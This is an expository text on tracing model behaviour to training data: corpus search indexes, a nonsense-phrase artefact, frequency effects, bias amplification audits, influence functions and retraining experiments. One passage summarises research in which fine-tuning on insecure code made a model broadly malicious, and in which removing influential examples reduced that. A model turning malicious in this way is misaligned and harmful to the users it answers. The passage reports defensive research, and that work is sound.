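Suppose a researcher has described an autoencoder feature as "song titles". The easiest check is to keep the description fixed and test it on text from several other sources, including passages that activate the feature only moderately. If the description still predicts the activations, it is not an artefact of the first dataset. If the top passages are now about something else, the researcher should compare how strongly they and the original top passages activate the feature. A feature for song titles should barely respond to text without songs, so the top passages there will activate it weakly and may have nothing in common. But if dated events activate the feature as strongly as songs did, the description was wrong or too narrow.

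The second check is to retrain the autoencoder on the same text with several new seeds. A feature that appears in nearly every run does not depend on the random initialisation. If a feature rarely reappears, the researcher can test whether the same subspace does and, if so, report the subspace instead. Training on different text as well shows whether a missing feature is absent from the model or only from the dictionary. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds and treating a set of features as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features".

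The last check applies the same tool to several untrained copies of the network. If they yield an equally good feature for song titles, the input words and the tool are enough to explain it, but if only the trained network does, the feature depends on training. Interpretability scores often don't distinguish trained from untrained networks, so the researcher needs a measure that does, such as stability across seeds or the range of tokens that activate a feature. A feature that passes all three checks probably reflects something the model learned, but it could still be a data artefact, and the researcher needs evidence from the training data to decide.

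## Searching and counting the training data

A dataset audit is a search or count of the training data to explain something a model does. OpenAI carried one out when it searched its fine-tuning data for goblins and raccoons. A web-scale corpus is harder to audit because of its size. A program that read ten million tokens a second would need almost six days to get through five trillion tokens, and would have to start again for each new phrase. Auditors therefore build an index first, which can take days but makes every later search fast.

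### Counting a phrase in trillions of tokens

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built their index from suffix arrays. A suffix is the stretch of text from some position to the end, and a suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in alphabetical order. Suppose the whole corpus is "the ski season and the ski lift", with its words numbered from 0 to 6. The sorted suffixes are:

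| Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 3 | and the ski lift |
| 6 | lift |
| 2 | season and the ski lift |
| 5 | ski lift |
| 1 | ski season and the ski lift |
| 4 | the ski lift |
| 0 | the ski season and the ski lift |

The suffix array is the left column. Suffixes that begin with the same phrase are next to each other, so the program only has to find the first and last of them to count them. Those that begin with "the ski" fill the last two rows, so the phrase occurs twice. The program finds the first and last suffixes by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has left to search. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 41 halvings are enough to find each one, and a phrase that occurs ten million times takes no longer to count than one that occurs twice.

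The index needs seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for a position, so an index of 1.4 trillion tokens takes up about 10 terabytes. On a corpus of that size, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Infini-gram covers four open corpora with 5 trillion tokens in total.

Raw web crawls are larger still. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed the text and stored only every 32nd position, recomputing the others as needed during a search. Their index is 44% of the size of the text, whereas an ordinary suffix array is about six times the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes, including three crawls from early 2025 by Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes copies of web pages. Searches are slower, however, and one for a string of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds.

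Xu and colleagues used the index to check whether test questions for language models were already on the web. They cut each test item into overlapping runs of 50 characters and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of the runs occurred in the crawl. They found that up to 40% of SQuAD, a reading test, was dirty. But for reading tests they searched for the passage, not the question, and SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia. A match therefore shows that a model could have read the passage before, which is less serious than having seen the question.

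A phrase's frequency on the web is only a rough guide to how often a model was trained on it, because developers filter the crawled text to build a corpus and may train the model on parts of that corpus several times.

### Tracing an answer to matching documents

To count a phrase, somebody must first suspect it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, start instead from a model's answer and look for parts of it that occur word for word in the training data. Their tool works with OLMo, a family of language models whose training data is public. For one of these models it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. It proceeds in five steps:

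1. Find the stretches of the answer that occur in the training data and cannot be made longer without losing the match. A stretch may not continue past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
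5. Rank the documents by how well their vocabulary matches the prompt and the answer.

The second step measures a phrase's distinctiveness by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. Four words that each make up one in a hundred tokens give a product of 10⁻⁸. Two words that each make up one in a million give 10⁻¹², so the shorter phrase counts as more distinctive.

The tool takes about 4.5 seconds to process an average answer. In one example, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story containing "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. In another, a line of arithmetic from a competition problem appeared in the post-training data, a hint that the model learned it at that stage.

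Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output. The hobbit phrase presumably occurs in many reviews, scripts and forum posts, so OLMo might have written it without seeing that particular story. To show that a document affected the output, researchers need an influence estimate or a model trained without that document.

Failing to find a match also proves little. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists sequences that models still completed word for word after a filter had removed training text that shared ten-token runs with them. Some are easy to explain. One is a table of contents that goes from Article III to Article IV and onwards, which a model can continue by counting, and others repeat sentences already in the prompt.

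Exact search also fails when somebody has reworded the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. Each search scored one divided by the rank of the true source, so 100% means the source always came first. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than another method. It did better on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable.

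*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) allows for some rewording by comparing words through static word embeddings. For the query "olympics gold medal", it lists words similar to "olympics" and discards those not in the corpus. It then extends each remaining word with words similar to "gold", discards the phrases not in the corpus, and does the same for "medal". This keeps the number of candidates manageable, and a search of 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 0.3 seconds. The method found copies of test questions that exact search had missed.

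But phrases with similar vectors don't always have similar meanings. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62, where identical phrases score 1, although they are different awards. The program also matches words only if they appear in roughly the same order as in the query, so it would probably miss a sentence that makes the same point in a different way. An auditor who wants every passage that associates engineers with men still has to think of the ways people might express that association.

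### Duplicates and near-copies

Some surveys describe a corpus as a whole instead of searching it for a particular phrase or answer. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports sixteen analyses of ten corpora, such as lists of the most common phrases, websites and document lengths. In the Pile, the most common run of ten tokens was a dash repeated ten times. More than 6% of the entries in the English part of LAION, Stable Diffusion's training data, came from a single address belonging to Shopify, which hosts online shops. A model trained on these images might well learn that shoes usually appear against a white background, which is a data artefact.

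Elazar and colleagues found duplicates by computing a hash of each document, a short code that is identical for identical texts and almost certainly different for different ones. In the English part of LAION, where the documents are image captions, about half were duplicates. Because only the captions were compared, two different photographs labelled "Front view" count as duplicates, but the same photograph with two different captions does not. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how often Stable Diffusion was trained on the same picture.

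Finding near-copies of a picture requires a nearest-neighbour search, because hashing the files matches only identical ones, and saving a picture at a different size changes the file. An image encoder such as CLIP turns every picture in the corpus into a vector, and the search returns the pictures whose vectors are closest to that of a chosen picture. Comparing billions of pictures is slow, so an index groups similar vectors and the search covers only the most promising groups, which can miss a few matches.

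The auditor also has to choose how similar two images must be to count as a match. A strict threshold misses crops and mirror images, while a loose one returns other photographs of the same subject. One sensible way to set the threshold is to crop, mirror and recompress some known pictures, then compare their similarity to the originals with the similarity between unrelated pictures. The result still depends on the encoder, which may not capture a small detail such as red patches on a woman's cheeks.

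A model may have memorised a generated face that has one near-copy in the corpus. If there are thousands of near-copies, the repetition is a likely reason the model generated the face, and often comes from shops or news sites reusing one file.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

In November 2022, a pseudonymous Russian chemist who investigates scientific fraud posted a comment about the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a published paper. No such technique exists. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, another investigator, Alexander Magazinov, then found the phrase in several more papers, most by authors from Iran. Magazinov suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. In that article, "vegetative" ends a line in the left column and "electron microscopy" is directly opposite in the right column, so software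 that reads straight across the page joins them.

*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the error to the digitisation of two articles from the 1950s. The phrase reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently because of an unrelated translation error. The Farsi word for "vegetative" differs by a single dot from the word for "scanning", and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique.

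Magazinov had wondered whether a language model picked up the scanning error and passed it on to the authors. This is unlikely for the 2017 and 2019 papers, which appeared before GPT-3, the earliest model in which Snoswell and colleagues found the phrase, but it remains possible for later ones. The phrase had appeared in 22 papers by April 2025.

To find out which models had learned the nonsense phrase, Snoswell and colleagues had them continue excerpts from the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In GPT-3.5, all 17 of the most probable continuations were versions of it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had also learned it. The team compared public information about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

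The scanning and translation errors are well documented, since anyone can check the columns and the Farsi words. That the models learned the phrase from the web is an inference, because nobody searched GPT-3's corpus for it. GPT-3 is also far larger than GPT-2 and better at memorizing rare text, so it might have learned the phrase from material that GPT-2 was also trained on but did not retain. The test also doesn't show whether GPT-3 learned the phrase from the scanning error or the translation error.

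Searching crawls from before the phrase became news would help. The crawls that Xu and colleagues indexed are from early 2025, when it was becoming news, so a count there would include articles that mock it. Counting the phrase in the Pile, which dates from 2020, would at least show whether it was in a large web-based corpus before the publicity.

The phrase is nevertheless an unusually clear data artefact. It came from the way people digitised and translated texts, and it doesn't correspond to anything in a laboratory. The publisher Elsevier still defended it at first as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", and only later issued a correction.

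### How often a fact must appear

A few occurrences may be enough for a model to repeat an odd phrase. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked how many a model needs before it represents a relation between things in a simple way. In "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", Miles Davis is the subject, the trumpet is the object, and playing an instrument is the relation. The relation is linear if one formula,

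o ≈ Ws + b,

takes the activation vector s of any musician to the vector o from which the model names the instrument. Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation, by measuring how small changes in s affect o.

They then tested whether the formula could control the model. For example, they used it to edit the activations for Miles Davis so that the model would say "guitar" instead of "trumpet". They call the share of such edits that worked "causality", and treat a score above 0.9 as almost perfectly linear.

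They searched for about 10,000 names and terms in the roughly 2 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. They counted a subject and object as co-occurring when both appeared in the same training sequence, the block of text that the model processes at once. This is more accurate than counting whole documents, because training often splits a long document, and the model may never process the parts together. For a third model, GPT-J, they had only document counts.

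Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Relations reliably scored above 0.9 on causality once their subjects and objects co-occurred, on average, about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. These thresholds held even early in training, which suggests that the number of examples matters more than the length of training.

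They are averages over a whole relation, though, and a few very common pairs could supply most of the total. Some relations became linear below the threshold. A model can also complete a fact correctly without representing it linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although the causality score was only 44% and a star and its constellation co-occurred about 21 times on average.

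The study compared relations without changing how often any of them appeared. Countries and their largest cities differ from stars and their constellations in more than frequency, so some other property might make a relation both common and easy to represent. Training models on corpora that differ only in the number of examples of a relation would show whether frequency itself makes the relation easier to represent.

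If frequency is the cause, then what a probe finds depends partly on what people like to write about. Every star belongs to a constellation and every country has a largest city, but a model may represent only the second relation neatly because people write more about cities online. Both relations are genuine structure, and only the difference in how well the model represents them would come from the corpus.

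### Does Stable Diffusion exaggerate the bias of its corpus?

Counting is harder when the auditor wants to compare the corpus with the model's output. Image generators tend to draw engineers as men and receptionists as women, and researchers disagree about whether Stable Diffusion only repeats the imbalance in LAION or makes it worse (bias amplification).

In *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024) searched LAION for pictures that CLIP scored as similar to the text "A photo of the face of a firefighter", and did the same for about 150 other occupations. The searches returned 1.83 million pictures. They then generated 250 pictures per occupation with the same prompts and used a classifier to label the faces in both sets as male or female. The gender imbalance was stronger in the generated pictures for 56% of occupations,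 about the same for 22% and weaker for 22%.

A percentage of occupations does not show how large the differences are. With 250 pictures and a share of women near one half, chance alone gives a standard error of about three percentage points, so some occupations may be in the wrong group. Friedrich and colleagues also point out that CLIP's own biases may affect what the search finds, and they chose a low similarity threshold to reduce the problem. If CLIP associates firefighters with men, for example, it will give pictures of female firefighters lower scores, and the corpus will look more male than it is. Amplification would then look smaller than it is.

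A different objection comes from Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They selected pictures by searching the captions for the names of 62 occupations, and measured amplification as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. For engineers, T was 25 and G was 10, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. The model seemed to have exaggerated the imbalance considerably.

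But some captions mentioned gender, as in "female engineer", and 40% of their pictures showed women. Of the pictures whose captions did not mention gender, only 10% showed women. Mixing the two groups equally gives the overall figure of 25%. The prompt "A photo of the face of an engineer" does not mention gender either, so the fair comparison is with the second group. For that comparison, T and G are both 10, so the amplification is zero.

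This happens because people tend to mention gender when it surprises them. For mechanics, 68% of the captions of women mentioned gender, compared with only 30% of the captions of men. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pictures of mechanics, 250 of them women. At those rates, 80 pictures of women and 525 pictures of men would have captions that say only "mechanic", so women would make up 80 / 605 ≈ 13% of that group. A model that learned these captions perfectly would draw women 13% of the time when prompted with "mechanic", even though women make up 25% of the mechanics in its training data.

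This is itself a data artefact, caused by how people write captions. Pictures whose captions say "mechanic" without specifying gender show men more often than pictures of mechanics do overall, and the model can reproduce that skew without adding to it.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for all occupations while making the captions and prompts more alike. The table shows the average results for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

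| Training pictures | Prompts | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 |
| Captions that do not mention gender | Four short prompts | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | Four short prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts that do not mention gender | Four short prompts | 4.35 |
| Any caption that names the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |

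Similarity matters because an occupation's name can mean different things on its own. Captions with "president" were often about heads of companies or associations, while the model usually drew the leader of a country.

The final figure of 0.68 points understates how much the model amplifies bias. Many of those captions state the person's gender, and the model followed such instructions 98% of the time, which leaves little room for bias. When Seshadri and colleagues counted only captions that do not mention gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Some of these captions may still hint at gender, for example by mentioning a beard or a first name that the filter did not recognise.

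The 4.35 figure is more useful for ordinary prompts, but amplification varied considerably between them. For "A photo of the face of a…", it fell to 1.11 points, but for "A portrait photo of a…" it was still 8.72. The effect of the word "portrait" remains partly unexplained. Matching can also remove real amplification from the comparison if the program that selects similar captions itself associates engineers with men, because it will then select captions of men.

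The result depends on the comparison set, and different sets suit different questions. All the pictures are the right set for judging whether Stable Diffusion's output would make the web more male, and 12.57 is then a fair description of what users get. But the share of women among all engineer pictures is an average over every kind of caption, whereas a prompt corresponds to only one kind. Captions that match the prompt are therefore the right set for judging whether training distorted what was in the corpus, and the distortion is then much smaller.

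Friedrich and colleagues selected pictures by appearance, so their set also includes women whose captions say "female firefighter". Their result is compatible with a model that mostly follows its captions. The two audits also used different occupations, classifiers and measures, so the 56% and 4.35-point figures do not directly contradict each other.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, call the evidence from the two audits inconclusive. They did not need to search for a comparison set, because they trained their own generators on already labelled photographs of celebrities and clothes. The generators took no prompts, so captions could not cause a mismatch. The team used a classifier to label 10,000 generated pictures and a set of real ones, then measured how much the share of each attribute differed between the two sets, in either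 direction.

The changes were small for attributes that are clearly present or absent, averaging 0.71 percentage points for faces and 0.98 for clothes. For attributes that vary by degree, they averaged 3.25 and 4.73. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to the classifier. A slight change in the generated faces moves more of them across the line between "young" and "not young" when many lie close to it.

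These results make it more plausible that mismatched captions caused much of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion. They can't confirm it, because Stable Diffusion depends on prompts and guidance, and the experiment deliberately left both out. The results are also a reason to distrust small differences in any audit that relies on a classifier.

If models did amplify bias, their pictures might make each new training corpus more biased than the last. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested this by replacing between 20% and 100% of the pictures in two existing datasets with ones from Stable Diffusion, then training other models on the altered datasets. Some biases grew and others shrank. The larger dataset had fewer than 3 million pictures, so web-scale training may give different results.

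### Closed corpora and the world outside

All of these audits except the phrase trace used public training data. Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, so Snoswell and colleagues had to infer the role of Common Crawl.

Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate how often a term appears in a model's hidden training corpus from how linearly the model represents it. They fitted a predictor on OLMo and tested it on GPT-J, whose training data they could check. Its estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the truth 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. When they fitted the predictor on GPT-J and tested it on OLMo, the figures were 49% and 41%.

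Individual estimates can be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times, but the predictor estimated 5,826 using the fact that she was Prince William's mother, and 131 using Prince Harry instead. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders can use it only when the developer has released the model. It might show whether a hidden corpus contains a lot of one kind of text, but it could not trace a single phrase.

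Even a complete corpus provides no independent measure of the world. Counting LAION's images can show that 25% of its engineer pictures are of women, but not what share of engineers are women. Seshadri and colleagues treat comparison with real-world statistics as a separate question from amplification. This requires other data, such as employment records, that are comparable with the pictures. Employment statistics usually cover one country, while photographs with English captions can come from anywhere, and a picture captioned "engineer" may show an actor hired by a stock agency.

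## Tracing a pattern to training examples and removing them

To find out whether a document that OLMoTrace matches to an answer affected that answer, a researcher would have to retrain the model without the document and compare the two models. Nobody can do this for each of three billion documents, so researchers usually estimate every document's effect from a single trained model instead, then retrain without the documents that have the highest estimates.

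### The influence of one example

An influence function is a formula for the effect of one training example on one output. It starts from a model whose parameters θ minimise the average loss over n training examples,

(1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ),

where L(z, θ) is small when the model predicts example z well. The output of interest is another piece of text, z′, such as a sentence that contains a suspicious phrase. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the full derivation, which has three steps.

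1. Give example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises (1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ) + ε L(z, θ). Setting ε to −1/n removes z completely.
2. Follow the change in the parameters. At a minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter) is zero. The extra weight adds ε∇L(z) to it, and the parameters have to shift until the total is zero again. They shift at the rate dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z). Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, a small shift is enough.
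3. Read off the change in the output by multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on z′.

With ε = −1/n, the result is

change in L(z′) on removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive value means that the model would predict z′ less well without z, so z supports the output.

A model with one parameter shows how good the approximation is. Suppose the training examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the model predicts the same value θ for all of them, and the loss is ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the average, 4. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the last number is 4 − 10 = −6. Removing the 10 should therefore change θ by −6/5 = −1.2, to 2.8. The average of the other four numbers is 2.5. The estimated change has the right sign but is too small, because removing one of five examples changes the data a lot. With a million examples the error would be negligible.

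Neural networks cause more serious problems. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but developers usually stop earlier, and in some directions the loss is flat or curves downwards. Researchers add a constant to the diagonal of H so that they can invert it, but this also changes what the formula estimates. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the resulting estimate describes how an already trained model responds to a change in one example's weight, and does not directly predict the effect of retraining.

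### Making the formula affordable

A network with 100 million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply the formula to language models with at least 810 million parameters. Its approximation, EK-FAC, ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it approximates the curvature using two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and the other for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so two matrices of a million entries each replace one of a trillion. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the response of the trained model rather than against retraining.

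TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in the same year, shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix with far fewer rows than the model has parameters. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, so a researcher can store one short vector per document and reuse it for every query.

A newer method, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), avoids the assumption about the minimum by differentiating through every step of the training run. It predicts the effect of changes in the training data almost exactly. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one such calculation takes about as much compute as training the model, and it predicts the effect of every possible removal on a single query. Each query needs its own calculation, so the method could be worthwhile for tracing one strange phrase but not for surveying thousands.

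### Checking the estimates by retraining

The standard test of an influence method, described in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), is to retrain models on random subsets of the training data and measure how well the method predicts their outputs. This test doesn't show whether the examples the method ranks highest have anything to do with the pattern being traced.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested that on GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and looked at the ten training sentences that most influenced each item. To isolate the property, they subtracted a training sentence's influence on the wrong version of the test sentence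 ("The boy hurt herself") from its influence on the right one ("The boy hurt himself").

With the best of three approximations of influence, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked training examples had the property when the test items were like "There are few cars". The figure was at most 51% for word order in questions and for words such as "anymore" that need a negative, 35% for facts such as the capital of Poland, and 30% for reflexives. An ordinary search for shared words scored 100% on reflexives, presumably because "himself" is easy to match, but was no better than the best influence method on anything else.

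Some of the apparent misses may be real influences. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could help a model learn to match "himself" with "boy". Others come from the method. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the most influential sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to their scaling of the gradients, which gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text. A reader who didn't know this might conclude that the model learns facts about places from such fragments.

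Dai and colleagues tested indirect influences on 15 points of English grammar in small models trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each point, they set aside the sentences that contained the construction, took the 60,000 most influential of the others, and trained a new model without those 60,000. One construction requires "themselves" after a subject like "a lot of patients who can sell some couch". Its indirect evidence included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the same pronoun but no clause inside the subject.

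Removing the indirect evidence for a point of grammar lowered accuracy on new test items by a median of 12 percentage points more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop appeared for all 15 points of grammar in all five starting models, and ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points. Removing the indirect evidence for a different point of grammar typically lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, so the method had not just found sentences that are useful for everything. In the five cases where enough sentences contained the construction itself, removing 60,000 of them lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence did. This is less surprising given that many more sentences with the construction remained in the corpus.

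These results support using influence estimates to shortlist documents, but not to blame a single document just because it ranks first. Dai and colleagues say their scores do not predict how large the effect of a removal will be.

*DATE-LM* (2025) comes closest to a search for a data artefact. It is a benchmark whose training data contains planted errors, such as Canada in place of Italy. Removing the ten examples ranked highest for each name and then retraining reduced the false answers more than removing examples chosen by simpler baselines. A planted error is probably an easier target than a natural one, because the rest of the corpus contradicts it.

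### Attributing an internal feature

The same formula works for patterns in a model's activations. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on z′ with the activation along a direction v, which can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. The influence of a training example is then

∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where a(x) is the activation vector for a test input x. High values go to examples that would strengthen the feature, whatever words they contain.

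They tried this on a known problem, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it malicious in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, ranked the examples, removed the top ones and fine-tuned again. Removing the examples with the most influence on an "evil" direction reduced malicious answers more than removing those the ordinary formula ranked highest. For an answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, the ordinary formula led to features for legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the new formula led to features for oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

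Kowal and colleagues chose the direction to represent evil, which partly explains the better match in topic. A badly chosen direction would also retrieve documents that match it, and an autoencoder feature may depend on the random seed. The retraining results are better evidence, although they come from small fine-tuning datasets and not a web-scale corpus.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced induction heads to training samples in Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, trained on web-scale data. Induction heads are components that help a model continue repeated text by making "B" more likely when "A" reappears after an earlier "A B". To measure each sample's influence on a head, they replaced the loss on z′ with a measure of this behaviour and used only the head's parameters. They then repeated part of the training without updates from the most influential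 samples, at most a tenth of the total. The heads formed later or more weakly, while leaving out the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Duplicating the influential samples made the heads form sooner.

Many of these samples look like rubbish, including lines of XML, database entries, LaTeX and a passage that repeats "Aczg" over and over. Such text is in a corpus because of how web pages and files are made and collected, yet it helped build a mechanism that is useful for ordinary prose. The samples affected when the heads appeared much more than whether they appeared. Without the influential samples, the heads eventually became about as strong, and they continued to develop when Chen and colleagues masked a random 95% of all samples.

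### Training without "a beautiful five days"

An investigator who already suspects certain examples can remove them and retrain the model without first estimating their influence. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Their corpus had about 100 million words, an amount a person might plausibly encounter, and contained the construction 2,448 times, in about 0.02% of the utterances. They removed these utterances, repeated others to keep the amount of text the same, and trained models from scratch with three seeds.

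Each test item compared a correct phrase with four faulty versions, made by swapping the adjective and number or leaving out a word. A model passed an item if it scored the correct phrase above all four, after an adjustment for how common the individual words are. Models trained on the full corpus passed 70% of the items, and models trained without any examples of the construction passed 47%. Even 47% is well above chance, since a model that ranked the five phrases at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time. Misra and Mahowald give chance as 6.25%, but that figure treats the four comparisons as independent, and they all involve the same correct phrase.

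Their search might have missed some examples, though it found 17 of the 18 in a sample they checked by hand. To simulate missed examples, they left 300 phrases with an invented, scrambled word order in the corpus. The results hardly changed, so a few hundred missed examples could not explain the 47%. In another control, they replaced all the original phrases with versions in an order like "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this corpus scored 37% on the invented order and 43% on the real construction, even though the real one had been removed, so something else in the corpus must support it.

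Misra and Mahowald also removed related material to see how this affected the unseen phrases. One group of 62,744 utterances treated a measurement as a single thing, as in "a few days" or "6 months is a long time". Removing these made the unseen phrases 36.5% less probable on average. Removing 15,781 phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine", which look more like the unseen phrases, made almost no difference.

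A simpler pattern in word order also had a large effect. In the corpus, an adjective is about 14.6 times as likely as a number to follow "a" or "an", which favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". Removing 571,874 utterances to make the two equally common lowered the models' scores more than removing the same amount of random text. It also lowered the scores of a simple model that only counts sequences of up to four words, while most of the other removals did not. The models' apparent knowledge of a rare construction therefore rested partly on related grammar and partly on which words usually follow "a" or "an", which the 47% score alone could not have shown.

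### Filtering at larger scale

Larger experiments have removed whole subjects from the training data. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text in which documents about the programming language Rust had only 3% of their normal share. They compared it with an unfiltered model at the point where both predicted other text equally well, so that a difference in general ability could not explain the result. The filtered model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time and the unfiltered one 76%. When the models wrote short Rust functions, 18% of the filtered model's attempts compiled, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's.

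When the filtered model was given the full corpus again, it closed half the gap in predicting terms with 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level. It had evidently already learned much of what Rust requires. The remaining documents, other programming languages and passing mentions of Rust could all have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The experiment took two training runs at this size, only one of each kind, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary with the seed.

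In chess, Marosi and Antal could remove every relevant example from the training data. They trained small models only on games without a check, then tested them on the first check in new games. These models ranked the player's move first among the legal replies 65% to 68% of the time, nearly as often as models trained on all games (68% to 71%). They had much more trouble recognising which replies were legal. Much of the apparent skill at answering checks is therefore general chess skill, and only part of it depends on examples of checks.

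Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from training data either by deleting medical documents or by hiding only the medical tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much less computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, the unfiltered model needed about 30 times less computation than the model trained without medical documents and over 7,000 times less than the one trained with medical tokens hidden.

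The difference between these figures suggests that much medical information is in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford recall being similarly surprised that GPT-2 learned some French from short quotations in English documents. Deleting every page about a face or a phrase could likewise leave traces of it in captions, lists and comments on other pages. If a pattern survives such a deletion, the first thing to check is whether the filter missed any examples.

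### How to read the outcomes

If a pattern disappears, the model depended on the removed examples, at least for that amount of training. Longer training might bring it back, as it did with the induction heads. The result also doesn't show that the examples were wrong. Removing every sentence that connects Warsaw with Poland may stop a model from naming the Polish capital, just as removing every paper that mentions "vegetative electron microscopy" may stop it from writing that phrase, even though the first is a fact and the second is a data artefact.

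If the pattern survives the removal, other data supports it, but that support may be another artefact. A model trained without the scanned articles from the 1950s could still learn "vegetative electron microscopy" from the Iranian papers, where the phrase comes from a second error. The circle of months survived the erasure of all links between months because seasonal words also reflect the order of the real calendar.

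All the experiments in this section selected training examples to remove by their content or influence. Removing everything from one kind of source would be a more direct test for a data artefact. For example, to test whether stock photography makes a model draw red umbrellas, a researcher could remove all the stock photographs rather than all the images of umbrellas. If the model then drew red umbrellas less often, with street photographs still in the data, the excess would have come from the stock photographs. If nothing changed, the pattern would be more likely to be genuine, unless other photographers had copied the same fashion.

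A change in the average score can also understate how many answers a removal affects. In the Wikipedia experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, the model trained on filtered text scored only 3.2 percentage points lower on 3,221 facts, a net loss of about 103. But it had lost 261 facts, so it must have gained about 158. Some gains occurred because the removal eliminated competing answers. For example, with Warsaw largely gone from the corpus, it no longer competes with Prague as an answer about the Czech Republic. Other gains may be due to chance, because the two models read their training text in different orders. Small changes are hard to interpret without repeated runs and random removals of the same size.

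### Small models and redundant examples

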